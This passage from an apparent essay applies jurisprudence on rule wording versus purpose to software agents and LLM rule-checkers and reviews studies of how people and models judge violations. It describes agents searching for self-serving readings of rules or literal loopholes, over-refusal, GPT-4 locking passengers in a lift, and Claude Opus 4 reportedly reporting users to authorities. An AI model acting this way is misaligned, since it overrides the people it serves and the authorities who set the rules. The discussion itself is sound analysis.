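3. A software agent can identify the purpose reliably.
4. It is entitled to act on what it finds.

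Therefore, the agent should read rules by their purpose.

Most of the trouble lies in the claims about the agent, but the claims about rules are also less simple than they look.

### Do rules depend on their purposes?

Hart had treated an ordinary car as a clear case of a "vehicle". The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that the car is an easy case only because everyone can see roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wants to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling in it. If Fuller is right, a program that seems to match words is relying on a purpose that somebody has already taken into account.

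Fuller then imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think the memorial would be an eyesore and cite the ban on vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls in the core of the rule or the penumbra.

In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) argues that Fuller's theory of language undercuts his own example. The veterans' truck is troubling only because it is a vehicle, whatever the rule is for. If they had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have cited the ban on vehicles. Words therefore have some meaning apart from a rule's purpose. This is how an American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can follow much of a New Zealand statute on it. A checker can match words without consulting a rule's purpose, but whether it should is still an open question.

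Hart had a different worry, that a decision can serve a purpose without doing good. Under the Nazis, courts sentenced people for criticising the regime. A judge could choose each sentence intelligently by asking what would best keep the public afraid. An agent that interpreted such a law by its purpose would only make the law more effective.

Hart also refused to count a rule's purposes as part of the rule. He argued that there cannot be borderline cases without lines, and that rules could not be said to control decisions if every case were open to reconsideration in the light of social policy. He later softened this position and, according to Schauer, accepted that a legal system could use purpose or intent, as well as language, to mark off its clear cases. But he never agreed with Fuller that any real legal system must interpret its rules by their purpose.

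### When does the wording defeat the purpose?

The truck is a slightly awkward example because something fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in any railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and snoring gently at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hadn't yet fallen asleep.

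If a rule against sleeping in a railway station is matched literally, a passenger who dozes off while waiting for a train is guilty, and a man who has settled down with a blanket but is still awake is not. Fuller asks whether a judge who convicted the man and acquitted the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he evidently thinks not. Since sleep is a physiological state, nobody can defend the passenger by arguing that he wasn't really asleep.

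Courts have faced similar conflicts. Schauer cites *United States v. Kirby*, in which the Supreme Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not cover an officer who arrested a mail carrier. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889), Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The majority and the dissent agreed that the wording of the statute on wills gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

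These cases support the premise, but they mix two complaints. A rule's wording may defeat the rule's purpose, or it may produce a result that is bad for some other reason. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court enforced the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The majority conceded that this sacrificed a great public benefit and millions of dollars. But the Act was presumably meant to protect species like this one, so interpreting it according to its purpose would not have helped anyone who objected to the cost.

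*Riggs* may be a case of the same kind. It is unjust for a murderer to inherit, whether or not this defeats the purpose of a statute about wills. An agent that tries to read rules by their purpose could therefore end up reading them by its own sense of justice. Schauer suspects that Hart would have objected to a judge who set aside both the wording and the purpose of a rule for the sake of fairness. Fuller might have been more sympathetic, since he thought that law as a whole had a purpose too.

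Courts also sometimes enforce wording that looks like a plain mistake. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required people to file a document "prior to December 31", and the Supreme Court applied the wording literally despite the argument that Congress obviously meant to include the 31st. An agent that followed this apparent intent and filed on 31 December would have missed the deadline.

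US courts have a narrower remedy for bad results, called the absurdity doctrine. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes it as letting a court disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. In an old example, a surgeon performs an emergency operation in the street and so breaks a law against drawing blood there, but no reasonable person would want to punish him.

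The truck wouldn't qualify, because some citizens want to keep it out and it isn't unreasonable to dislike an eyesore. On this definition, the doctrine also wouldn't justify fining the man with the blanket, because it deals with the bad results of applying a provision, and the wording doesn't cover him.

### Can an agent find the purpose?

An agent may not need to know exactly what a rule is for. Fuller's remark about the noisy car suggests a cautious method, in which the agent lists the plausible purposes and departs from the wording only if all of them favour doing so. Any sensible purpose of a law against bloodshed would let the surgeon operate. In the truck's case, the purposes conflict. A council that cares about quiet or safety has no reason to exclude a truck that never moves, but one that cares about the look of the park might. The agent would then at least know that it couldn't settle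 the question.

Even a clear purpose can be hard to apply. He and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, run a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. An earlier passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown got in and insisted on going to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

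This is a single dialogue with an old model, and newer ones might well handle it better. GPT-4 was right that the First Law is meant to protect people, but that purpose can be a reason either to lock the doors or to open them.

He and colleagues point out that judges have help with such questions. Legislatures leave records of their deliberations, agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and higher courts review how lower ones interpret the law. Developers who train a model on written principles have few equivalents. A model told to minimise harm might count only physical injury in one case and include damage to someone's reputation in the next. The researchers found that clearer rules and explicit instructions about interpretation both made a panel of interpreters more consistent, though a panel can still agree on the wrong reading.

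When a rule's wording and purpose rarely conflict, an agent must be very reliable at judging the purpose to do better than one that follows the wording. Suppose that the purpose sets the right answer and that the wording conflicts with it in 20 of every 1,000 cases. An agent that follows the wording makes 20 mistakes. An agent that judges every case by the purpose, and is right 95 per cent of the time, makes 50 mistakes, most of them in cases where the wording was fine. If its error rate is the same in both kinds of case, it does better than the literal agent only when that rate is below 2 per cent, which is how often the wording gives the wrong answer.

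These figures are invented, and they count all mistakes as equally bad, though a mistake that harms the surgeon's patient is worse than most. Still, the rarer the conflicts are, the more accurate an agent has to be before looking for them prevents more mistakes than it causes. It can be right more often by departing from the wording only in glaring cases, which is roughly what courts are supposed to do under the absurdity doctrine.

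### Who gave the agent the authority?

One reason to let an agent act on a rule's purpose is that it can't avoid interpreting the rule. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges, who extend the patterns in earlier decisions to a new case much as a model extends the patterns in its training data. Both may have to choose between answers that fit those patterns equally well, and choosing by the rule's purpose seems better than choosing at random.

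This supports using a rule's purpose in the penumbra, where the wording leaves a choice, but gives much less support for overriding clear wording. Caputo himself asks whose values should settle such choices. A judge also publishes reasons that later courts can use, while an agent at a park gate may leave no explanation.

Schauer's defence of rules is the most serious objection to the claim that an agent may act on a rule's purpose instead of its wording. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that people treat its wording as binding even when it conflicts with the rule's purpose. The council could have told drivers to stay out unless their entry would do no harm. It banned vehicles instead, so drivers no longer decide whether their entry would do harm. An agent that makes this decision uses a power that the council kept for itself, even if the agent decides correctly.

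In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) presents rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. In his article on the park, he accepts that people sometimes have to live with a bad result, because the alternative is to let judges, bureaucrats and police officers modify rules to achieve what they think best, and they may be mistaken.

Schauer says that rules have "presumptive" force in the legal systems he knows best, which means that strong enough reasons can override them. Whether someone may override a rule depends on their role. A common-law judge deciding a case may change a rule that comes from earlier judgments rather than a statute, and Schauer has little doubt that Hart would have expected such a judge to add an exception for war memorials. A traffic officer enforcing a fixed speed limit has far less power, since she may not decide which speeding drivers to excuse.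 A software agent usually has no official role, so it can hardly claim more power than the officer.

Schauer adds that authority looks different to those who impose it and those who are subject to it. The council wants drivers to obey the ban even when they disagree with it, but a driver who is certain that her car will do no harm sees little reason to stay out. Alexander, in *The deceptive nature of rules*, suggests that rules work best when people understand them in a way that isn't quite true. A designer, however, can decide in advance how much weight a software agent will give the wording, and doesn't have to hope that the agent will overestimate the rule.

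### Readings that suit the agent

The judge in Mary's case gains nothing from either verdict. An agent with a parcel to deliver does gain something from finding that the ban doesn't apply. Suppose there are five plausible purposes for the ban, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of permitting the agent's route. The probability that at least one of them permits it is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

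So an agent that looks through the purposes until it finds one that lets it in will succeed about five times in six. Each purpose is plausible and no step needs to be dishonest, because the bias comes only from when the agent stops looking. Designers could reduce it by fixing the purpose before the agent knows its route, or by having a separate program that isn't responsible for the delivery interpret the rule.

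A literal agent can search for gaps in the wording in much the same way. If the council's definition of "vehicle" mentions only carrying people, an agent that compares thousands of plans will soon find one that uses the grocery robot. A human courier might have found it too, but would probably have tried fewer plans.

Literal enforcement has the opposite fault of punishing people whom most officials would let go. A literal enforcer would fine the snoring passenger and prosecute the surgeon, just as some of the West Point speed-limit programs issued a ticket for every reading above the limit. Letting an agent choose between wording and purpose case by case would probably be the worst arrangement, since it could then pick whichever one permitted its action.

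### Relaxing, tightening, excusing and condemning

The arguments so far don't all apply to the same kind of departure. It matters whether the agent is deciding what it may do itself or judging someone else, and whether the departure makes the rule stricter or more lenient.

| Departure | Example | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| An agent relaxes its own duty | An electric delivery robot enters the park because it causes no pollution | Self-serving interpretation; lack of authority |
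| An agent tightens its own duty | A robot outside the definition of "vehicle" stays out anyway | Over-refusal |
| A checker excuses someone else | An enforcement program lets the sleeping passenger go | Lack of authority |
| A checker condemns someone else | The program fines the man with the blanket | The bar on analogy in criminal law; lack of authority |

An agent that relaxes its own duty has an interest in the answer, nobody has authorised it to make exceptions, and it may be wrong about the rule's purpose. The absurdity doctrine gives it some support for departing from the wording in extreme cases, because a court would probably reach the same conclusion. In other cases it should follow the wording or ask someone with authority. For a delivery robot, waiting for an answer rarely does much harm.

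Tightening a rule is much easier to defend than loosening it. Nobody needs permission to do more than the law requires, so Schauer's objection has little force, and a robot that stays out because it can see what the council wanted isn't exploiting a loophole. Schauer noticed that officials seem to claim less authority when they narrow a rule than when they widen it, but an agent interpreting its own duties seems to claim more authority when it narrows them.

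Tightening still has drawbacks. An agent that goes too far will over-refuse, which means declining a lawful action as if it were forbidden, and the person who wanted the groceries will go without. It can also harm bystanders. GPT-4 took a strict view of its own duty to prevent harm, and two passengers ended up locked in a lift. An agent may refrain from acting because it reads its duties broadly, but that reading doesn't entitle it to interfere with other people.

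A checker that excuses someone else usually has nothing to gain, and wrongly excusing someone is often less serious than punishing the wrong person. A program that checks its own company's conduct is an exception, and belongs with the agents that relax their own duties. The objection from authority remains, since Schauer's traffic officer has no power to absolve drivers either. A checker can respect this limit by reporting that the passenger's conduct fits the wording of the offence but perhaps not its purpose, and leaving the decision to an official. If no official will look at the report, as with fully automatic fines, whoever set up the system needs to authorise the exceptions beforehand.

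The case for literal matching is strongest when a checker would otherwise condemn someone the wording doesn't cover. In criminal law, the ban on reasoning by analogy protects such people. Hart discusses a rule against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines, and the case of someone who took an aeroplane. He writes that a court that gives "vehicle" its everyday meaning may seem mechanical, but may be acting on the conviction that this is fairer in a criminal statute, even if it sacrifices other values. He and colleagues mention a related doctrine that lets courts strike down a law too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement.

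The man with the blanket is therefore the weaker half of Fuller's example, since the offence is a misdemeanour and he didn't sleep. Fuller would answer that "sleep" in this statute could mean something like settling down to spend the night, so the judge is interpreting the word rather than reasoning by analogy. That may be right, but the two are hard to tell apart, and the man should be able to dispute the point in court. A program could reasonably refer his case to a prosecutor, but it shouldn't report a violation.

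There are already signs that a model may condemn people by its own standards. He and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it judged their actions "egregiously immoral". Anthropic hadn't explicitly programmed this behaviour. He and colleagues suggest that vague principles, such as preferring whatever is less risky for humanity in the long run, may contribute to it, though they admit a causal link is hard to establish.

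The bar on analogy is a rule of criminal law. In private law, courts do extend rules to similar cases, as Dutch courts did for tenants whose landlord gave the house away. A checker that predicts the outcome of a civil dispute should allow for this and present the result as a prediction.

### Breaking a rule openly

Suppose a delivery robot carrying a defibrillator is waiting outside the park when someone inside collapses. The robot could reinterpret the ban on vehicles by deciding that a robot on a rescue isn't a "vehicle". Or it could accept that it is a vehicle, go in, and report that it broke the ban to save a life. It drives along the same path in both cases, but a checker should record them differently. Reinterpretation makes one of the ban's conditions false, so the verdict is "not applicable". In a justified violation, the verdict is "violated", and the robot gives its reason for breaking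 the ban.

Values can supply that reason. Bench-Capon ranked values to work out what should count as a vehicle in each kind of park. An agent could instead use such a ranking to compare actions, leaving the definition of "vehicle" as it is. Entering the park slightly endangers people on the path, but staying outside may let someone die. If saving a life ranks above avoiding a small risk to pedestrians, the violation is justified.

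Shams and colleagues designed an earthquake agent that instead subtracts penalties from the value of its own goals. That agent would enter the park for any parcel worth more than the fine. A justification has to rest on values that the council or a court would recognise, not on the delivery fee.

Violating the ban openly also answers part of Schauer's objection. The robot disobeys the council but doesn't claim the power to decide what the ban covers, and the council can still excuse the violation, impose a fine or amend the rule. Reinterpreting the ban might leave no violation on record to review. It also raises the question of why the same robot counts as a vehicle on one day but not another.

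This approach doesn't prevent self-serving reasoning, because an agent could search for convenient values just as it could search for convenient purposes. It does make such reasoning easier to detect, because each excuse appears in the log beside a violation. For example, a robot that reported 40 medical emergencies a month would attract attention. Designers who want an agent to obey the law without exception might forbid justified violations. But the robot with the defibrillator could then get through the gate only by deciding that it wasn't a vehicle, so the ban would give it a reason to stretch the definition.

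## How people and language models judge whether a rule was broken

Fuller's sleeping passenger and Hart's car in the park are imaginary cases, and philosophers could argue about them only from their own intuitions. Researchers have since put similar cases to members of the public, and more recently to language models, to measure how much a rule's wording and its purpose each affect judgments about whether it was broken.

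### Four visitors to a restaurant

The management of a restaurant posts a notice, "Dogs are forbidden", to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people about four visitors:

| Visitor | Violates the wording? | Violates the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky brings her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
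| Paula brings her squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh takes a friend to lunch | No | No |

Participants rated how far they agreed that the visitor broke the rule, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This is a two-by-two design. Every combination of wording and purpose occurs once, so researchers can separate the two influences. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the average ratings for Vicky, Louis, Paula and Josh, then

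$$
T = \frac{(a-c)+(b-d)}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{(a-b)+(c-d)}{2}
$$

where $T$ is the effect of violating the text and $P$ is the effect of violating the purpose. Someone who matched the notice literally would give ratings of 7, 7, 1 and 1, so $T$ would be 6 and $P$ would be 0. Someone who cared only about noise would give 7, 1, 7 and 1, and the two effects would swap.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and kept 115 after excluding incomplete and inattentive responses. Each person judged 16 cases, four each about the restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. Some people read vignettes from an earlier study, and the rest read new ones the researchers wrote to match.

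Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected people's verdicts. Violating the wording raised the average rating by 3.1 points in the old vignettes and 2.8 in the new ones, about half the increase that literal matching would produce. A checker that matched literally would judge the cases of Louis and Paula with far more certainty than the public does.

The vignettes state the purpose of each rule, so the experiment shows how people use a purpose they have been told. It doesn't test whether they can work out the purpose themselves, which was the hardest step for Mary's judge and would be for a software agent too.

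### Quick verdicts and slow ones

The weight people give to the wording also depends on how long they have to think. In an experiment published in 2023, Brian Flanagan and others made some participants answer within 4 seconds and made others wait 15 seconds first. The answer was a simple yes or no. Nunes and colleagues report the effects, given here in percentage points:

| Effect on the share of "yes, broke the rule" answers | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds |
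|---|---|---|
| Violating the wording | 48 | 66 |
| Violating the purpose | 39 | 24 |

People condemned a case like Louis's more often than one like Paula's, by about 9 points when they answered in a hurry and about 42 points after a delay (the first row minus the second). With time to think, people came much closer to literal matching.

The explanation offered in that research is that people have an immediate moral reaction, which a delay lets them suppress. That may be right, but the delayed group also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, so the delay wasn't the only difference between the groups. Writing a justification could itself lead people to follow the rule's wording, because a verdict is easy to defend by pointing to the notice.

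A developer who wants a checker to judge as people do therefore has to choose which people to imitate, for example a waiter at the door, who has a few seconds to decide, or a court, which may have months.

### Asking for facts instead of a verdict

A checker like those in the earlier sections gets the facts from someone and then applies the rule itself. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on people in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it reports too many violations, although it seems harmless if the rule depends only on those facts.

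The researchers wrote four fictional codes, covering dogs in an apartment building, office or school clothing, school meals and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photos or short texts, and 20 people judged each photo or text under each of two conditions.

In the factual condition, people marked which features on a list were present, without being told about the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation if a person had marked any of the three features. In the normative condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

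The factual condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 38 per cent of individual meal photos, and for 63 per cent of those showing meals whose features people disagreed about.

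Suppose 20 people look at a photo of a fairly big dog, and 11 say it is large. Another 20 look at the same photo, and only 8 say the dog breaks a rule against large dogs. These numbers are invented, but the 15-point gap is typical of the pet code. A landlord who followed the majority would exclude the dog based on the first group's answers but admit it based on the second group's.

Part of the gap could come from the arithmetic of the rule. If a person has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly marking each of three features, the chance of at least one mistake is

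$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

and one mistake is enough to create a violation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in the normative condition also marked the individual features less often, in 11 cases out of 12.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They told a third group the purpose of the features, such as that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces, but this group's answers still differed from those in the normative condition. Whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features made no significant difference, nor did whether the question was about violation or compliance.

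The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict might harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a bad description, but if the dog is found to violate a rule, its owner could lose their home.

### What factual labels do to a trained model

The gap between factual and normative labels also affects machine learning models trained to imitate people's labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the normative labels as the correct answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none.

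Accuracy fell about as much as it would have if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or thrown away 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For the forum comments, replacing the factual labels with normative ones improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, compared with only 2.1 per cent from switching to a larger model. Developers put a lot of effort into choosing models but often take their labels from whatever dataset is cheap.

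The study used small classifiers that learned the rule from 2,000 examples, whereas a current language model can read the rule itself. A developer could still recreate the problem by having the language model list the facts and an if-then program decide whether the rule was broken. The study didn't test that setup.

It also doesn't prove that the factual answers were wrong. If the rule defined "large" as more than 20 kilograms, weighing the dog would settle the question, and leniency towards a dog of 22 kilograms would be a mistake. For vague terms, though, the lenient verdict has some merit. Legal systems often make the accuser prove a violation, and people who resolve close calls in the owner's favour are doing something similar.

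The hotel's privacy officer, who had to enter whether a risk to the guests was unlikely, knows that her answer decides whether the hotel has to notify the authority. A technician filling in the same field on a form about server security might answer differently, even with the same evidence. A checker that takes facts from both would be mixing labels made for different purposes.

### Language models and the four visitors

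Earlier studies found that language models' verdicts on rule violations correlate very highly with people's. However, those studies used vignettes that were already online, so the models might have seen them during training, perhaps with the results. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new vignettes. They finished collecting answers in January 2025, and none of the models had training data from after May 2024.

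The first experiment covered GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, with 240 separate runs of each. Both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected all four models' ratings. On the new vignettes, violating the wording raised the ratings by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and violating the purpose raised them by 2.4 to 3.2. The wording affected the models' ratings less in the new vignettes than in the old ones. People's ratings shifted in the same direction, but only by a tiny amount. The researchers hadn't predicted this shift.

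The results make it unlikely that the models were repeating memorized answers. They are weaker evidence of how the models would handle an unfamiliar kind of case, because the new vignettes closely resemble the old ones. For example, a blind man's guide dog became a disabled man's service dog, and a naughty monkey became a squawking parrot. A model that had learned the published pattern could have applied it to these cases fairly easily.

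In a second experiment, the researchers used newer and cheaper models that a court or company might run at scale. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) and reversed the scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". The rule's wording and purpose still affected the models' verdicts in every condition, and wording always had the larger effect. The correlation between the models' verdicts and people's average verdicts was at least 0.78, with a median of 0.91.

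Those correlations sound more impressive than they are, because half the cases are easy. Nearly everyone agrees about Vicky and Josh. Suppose people's average ratings for the four visitors were 6, 4, 3 and 1, so that the wording had an effect of 3 points and the purpose an effect of 2. A model that ignored purpose completely would still have a correlation with people of

$$
r = \frac{T}{\sqrt{T^2+P^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.83
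$$

The better evidence that these models respond to purpose is that violating the purpose changed their ratings when the wording stayed the same.

### Where the models part company

Two models can both respond to wording and purpose and still disagree about Louis. The third experiment repeated the study of quick and slow verdicts. It gives the share of cases in which two of the models found a violation:

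| Case, and what the prompt told the model | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording violated, 4 seconds to answer | 89% | 54% |
| Only the wording violated, 15 seconds to reflect | 98% | 70% |
| Only the purpose violated, 4 seconds to answer | 18% | 46% |
| Only the purpose violated, 15 seconds to reflect | 24% | 49% |

Claude's judgments were close to literal matching, while Gemini's barely leaned either way. A company that replaced one model with the other would change how it enforces its rules, even if the rules stayed the same.

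Telling Gemini that it had 15 seconds raised its rate of violation verdicts by 16 percentage points when a case violated only the wording. The instruction should have made no difference, because each model had to produce a single number and got no extra computation. Instructions about time didn't affect GPT-4o or Llama 3.2, but they affected all four newer models. People give purpose less weight after a delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction, but Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave purpose more weight after the supposed delay. These effects were much less stable across system prompts than the effects of wording and purpose.

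In Nunes and colleagues' view, a model that ignores the time limit shows mastery of the concept, while one that copies the human pattern may be relying on memory. But some of the prompts told the model that it was a participant in a study, and a model playing a hurried participant might reasonably answer as a hurried person would. Which explanation is right hardly matters to anyone building a checker, because either way an irrelevant sentence in the prompt can change the verdict.

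Some recent models can do extra reasoning before they answer, which is closer to having more time. The last of the five experiments varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS, bringing the total to 13 models. For most of them, more reasoning had no detectable effect on the verdicts.

At higher reasoning effort, the judgments of two language models shifted from a rule's wording towards its purpose. GPT-OSS found fewer violations, and in Claude Sonnet 5 the effect of violating the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. People given more time had shifted towards the wording.

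The higher effort setting may not have made the models reason much more, however. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out its reasoning in only 3 of 24 responses at high effort. When models did write out their reasoning, it tended to be about the rule's wording, even in cases that violated only the rule's purpose. So the experiment can't rule out that longer reasoning would matter if the models actually did it.

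### One model is not a crowd

People's ratings of the same case also vary more than a single model's ratings do across repeated runs. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation for a case was 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 across runs of the same model, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. The researchers had already adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the spread among people as closely as possible.

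If 60 people in 100 think that Louis broke the rule, a model that always gives the majority's answer hides the views of the other 40. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this can do harm when a term has several legitimate readings. They describe an Iowa school district that in 2023 had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". The district had ChatGPT screen the whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

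Librarians also have to choose a reading of "sex acts", but they may choose different ones, parents can ask them to explain, and one librarian can overrule another. A single model applies the same reading to every book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to settle on one interpretation to be useful, and their argument is conceptual, so they don't measure how often the harm occurs. A compliance checker could partly address the problem by reporting how divided people are likely to be. Running one model a hundred times won't reveal that division, because its answers vary little between runs.

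### Nine ways to ask the same question

A language model can give consistent verdicts when the same prompt is repeated, even though its verdict depends on the prompt's wording. US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a legal text, and at least one federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has consulted chatbots. He asked them about "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, where a contractor wanted his insurer to cover claims over a trampoline he had installed in a family's backyard.

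Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes of this kind. They phrased the question in nine ways. One asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the options to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was, or was not, covered. The researchers converted every answer to "covered" or "not covered".

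The 15 models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and one of the 138 disputes. An instruction-tuned version of Llama with 70 billion parameters changed its rate of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points when the statement it had to agree with changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered".

Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether someone disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive phrasings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases. GPT-4 was the most stable model, giving the same verdict under at least eight phrasings for 68 of the 138 disputes.

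Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with over 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. With the best phrasing of the question, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time. The researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for its probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, an artist filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage as an "escape of water", but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

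These results are still relevant even though the models are old. Most were also small, several had no training in following instructions, and GPT-2 could not have been expected to judge well. Nunes and colleagues report more encouraging results for newer models, but they averaged hundreds of answers to test whether wording and purpose affect the average. The study of older models tested whether a particular verdict stays the same when the phrasing changes. A model whose average answers respond to wording and purpose can still fail that second test, which matters because a person accused of breaking a rule gets a single verdict.

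The newer study also used only questions about whether the person *broke* the rule, even when it reversed the answer scale, so it doesn't show whether the same models would give consistent answers about whether she *complied*. People's answers do seem to be consistent, judging by the check on the dress codes and pet codes. Until someone shows the same for current models, a checker should ask both questions and refer the case to a person if the answers conflict. Otherwise, a party with a stake in the outcome could rephrase the question until the model gave the verdict they wanted.

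### Measuring disagreement among model judges

He et al. tried to make model judges more consistent by rewriting the rules and by telling the judges how to interpret them. The rules were 56 principles adapted from a constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. For each of 5,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, a model judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule.

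The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges answer "yes", the entropy of their verdicts is

$$
H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)
$$

with $H = 0$ when they are unanimous. An even split gives 1, the maximum. With twelve judges, a single dissenter gives about 0.41 and three dissenters give about 0.81, so the measure rises steeply with the first few disagreements. The researchers averaged it over all the conversations.

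To test the rewriting, they needed a range of interpreters. They took one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it twelve different interpretive strategies. One told it to read rules narrowly, one told it to read them broadly, and the other ten came from canons of interpretation, the rules of thumb that courts use for reading statutes. A second, smaller model then proposed new versions of a rule. In the more successful method, it learned by trial and error from a score:

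$$
\text{score} = 0.8\,(1 - \text{average entropy}) + 0.2\,(\text{similarity to the original wording})
$$

The researchers applied this to the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among the twelve strategies. These are the average entropies over the 5,000 conversations for the best versions that kept roughly the original meaning:

| What the response must do under the original rule | Original | Rewritten |
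|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by 72 to 95 per cent after the rewrite. For the rule on overall threats, the original average was equivalent to one dissenter among twelve in every conversation. The new average was equivalent to one dissenter in about 8 per cent of conversations and none in the rest.

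Some of the disagreement may have come from judging responses to which a rule didn't apply. The new version of the rule about torture forbids responses that "promote or condone" it. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture, and a recipe for soup neither opposes it nor condones it. A strict judge could mark the recipe as a violation of the original rule while a relaxed one let it pass, but both would let it pass under the new rule. The judges could answer only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't report that a rule didn't apply. Allowing a "not applicable" verdict might have removed much of the disagreement without rewriting any rules.

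The rewrite also changed what the rule requires. A response that describes slavery neutrally satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and for each version in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

Rewrites from the other method, which prompted the small model for better versions, did badly on this check. The method turned "minimise long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour. The new rule scores well on consistency because judges with different philosophies can agree on whether a response contains a song, but it no longer addresses long-term risks.

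### Telling the judges how to interpret

The second approach left the rules unchanged and used a panel of five different models. The models often disagreed when they had no instructions about interpretation. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For the five most divisive rules, He and colleagues then told all the models to follow the same strategy, trying each of the twelve in turn. Entropy was highest or nearly highest without instructions for all five rules, so most strategies reduced disagreement at least somewhat.

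None of the twelve strategies worked for every rule. Nearly all of them helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only one resolved more disagreement than it created when the rule required responses to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Instructing the models to read rules narrowly or broadly reversed many of the judgments they made without an instruction. By default, the models tended to read rules broadly, so a developer who doesn't specify a reading will tend to get a broad one without realizing it.

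In more than 85 per cent of conversations, the five models disagreed over the rule that responses must recognise universal equality. But when one model applied the twelve strategies, its judgments on this rule were the most stable, with an entropy of at most 0.029. Changing the instructions evidently doesn't reproduce the differences between models. The rewritten rules got their low scores with a single model, so five different models might still disagree about them.

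### Agreement with the public and legal correctness

Some legal questions depend partly on what the public thinks. If a court has to decide how an ordinary speaker would understand "landscaping", a model that reliably predicted ordinary speakers' judgments would be useful evidence. At its best, GPT-4 was wrong about the majority view in one dispute out of six, which is too often for this purpose, though later models may do better.

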